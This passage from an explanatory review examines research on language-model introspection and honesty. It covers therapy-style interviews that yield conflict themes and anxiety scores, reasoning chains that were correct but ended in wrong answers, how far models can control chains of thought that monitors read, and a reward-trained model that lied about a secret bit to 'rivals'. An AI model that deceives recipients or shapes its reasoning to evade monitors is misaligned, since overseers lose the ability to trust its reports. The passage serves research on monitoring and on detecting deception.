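Only the ban on training words had a clear overall effect. The other results are inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect, because four of the five intervals include differences of more than half a standard deviation. For the conversation history, the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.5 standard deviations but not one of 0.3 standard deviations. The message that contradicted the model also mentioned training and punishment, which may have prompted the model to write about them again.

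Khadangi and colleagues also emphasise that the first answer contained an average of 2.33 themes whether or not the session kept its history. The two conditions are identical at the first question because there is no history yet, so equal averages would be expected under any explanation. The result does show that the themes don't need a long conversation to develop.

They conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema" and that the framing of the conversation determines how it appears. This explanation is hard to test because it allows the themes to persist and their expression to change. A model that has learned from many texts about AI training and many accounts of therapy could produce the same story in every new chat, just as it can name the same capital city each time. Consistency between chats is therefore evidence of a stable tendency in the output, but not of what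 causes it.

Some of the themes are also true, since developers do train, evaluate and restrict these models. When the prompt required unemotional answers in the third person, shame no longer appeared in any of the 175 answers, while 99% still mentioned limits or constraints and 60% mentioned training. The remaining content could be ordinary technical description with no conflict in it.

The anxiety scores are further evidence against reading the text as a direct report. In a separate set of 100 sessions, the researchers gave the models the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21, and varied the interviewer's manner. The average score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with one who reframed each answer, both in the moderate range for humans. It was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and zero with one who declined to engage emotionally. The models recognised the test in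 every session. A lasting anxious state would probably not vanish with a change of interviewer. The warm conversation might create a temporary state, but we can't tell from the answers whether it did or whether the models changed role.

A model could tell a vivid story about conflict when its vectors contain no conflicting information, or answer in one flat sentence when they do. Khadangi and colleagues propose probing and steering open models as a next step. A useful test would develop an internal measure of competing demands on ordinary tasks, then check whether it also rises when a model gives its therapy answers and stays low when the model writes an equally emotional story about somebody else.

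### Correct steps before a wrong answer

A model can draw on its reasoning text when it writes the answer, but Rao and colleagues found cases in which the text was right and the answer was wrong. In their main test, each problem defines a logical operator and applies it repeatedly. For example, ZENT gives True when its two inputs differ. In the two-step problem (True ZENT False) ZENT True, the first step gives True, and the second gives False because both inputs are now True.

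Claude Sonnet 4 gave the wrong answer to 31 of 450 seven-step problems. According to the paper, in all 31 cases the model worked through every step correctly and reached True, then answered False. An evaluator who read only the steps would have marked all 31 as correct. When the researchers gave these chains of steps to Claude and GPT-4o in new conversations and asked for the value at the last step, Claude was right every time and GPT-4o was right 30 of 31 times.

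Rao and colleagues describe the reasoning in these replies as both correct and faithful, and locate the failure in the output. Its correctness is easy to check, but its faithfulness is doubtful, because if the written steps had determined the answer, it would have been True. Something else must have affected the answer, perhaps a tendency to answer False after a long chain, as the paper suggests. The written steps therefore don't fully explain how the model arrived at False, even though they solve the problem correctly. The follow-up questions don't settle whether the reasoning was faithful, because any careful reader could answer them by finding the values in the text.

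The individual errors were also less stable than the paper implies. It calls them structural because their overall rate hardly changed with the sampling temperature (57, 53 and 51 errors per 900 trials). But when the researchers repeated the 31 original problems at temperature zero, only 46% went wrong in the same way. Every error was a False in place of a True, so it would also be worth reading the raw replies to rule out a fault in the program that extracted the answers.

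In this setting, a prompt that made Claude look up and state the result of each step reduced errors on 300 seven-step problems from 34 to zero. This suggests that the layout of a model's reasoning affects how reliably the model uses it.

Reasoning text can also give a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced the answer. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues on explanations that differ from the model's actual process. When a model flags a conflict in its reasoning but not in its answer, the text doesn't establish that the conflict affected the choice.

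People who monitor reasoning text also need to know how far a model can deliberately shape it. According to Aoki and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) finds that models have less control over their reasoning text than over their final answers. This is reassuring because limited control makes it harder for a model to leave out a revealing step on request. The text can still be incomplete, because a model can carry out part of a computation in its vectors without writing it down.

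### Why a gap is not proof of deception

Deception in the ordinary sense requires a speaker to make a false statement because of what it will lead someone else to believe. A conflict between the statement and some internal information is not enough. Claude's 31 wrong answers don't fit this description, since the correct value was visible one line earlier. The risk experiments don't either, because the researchers created the mismatch themselves. A misplaced threshold or a mishandled negation can also make a model's answer differ from a correct internal judgement, without the reader's beliefs playing any role.

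An evaluator could test for deception by keeping the facts the same and changing who receives the answer or what follows from it. Jayabahu's reward-trained model reported the same secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals, which is much closer to deception than a simple gap between access and response. But the model could do this without representing what the rival will believe. It could have learned a simpler rule, such as reversing the bit whenever the prompt contains the word "rival". Testing it with new recipients whose interests are clear only from the context would help distinguish these possibilities.

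Agreement between a model's text and a probe needs the same caution. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 out of 68). Now suppose the probe has only learned to detect the word the model is about to give. The two then always agree, but they are right only 80% of the time.

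A model's text and a factuality probe can also make the same mistake. After the conversation about chakras, Gemma's answers and the probe both favoured false claims. Their agreement would have made the model look honest and well informed. To know how far to trust such agreement, evaluators need to measure how often the text and the probe are wrong together, using questions with known answers and conversations similar to the ones they want to monitor.
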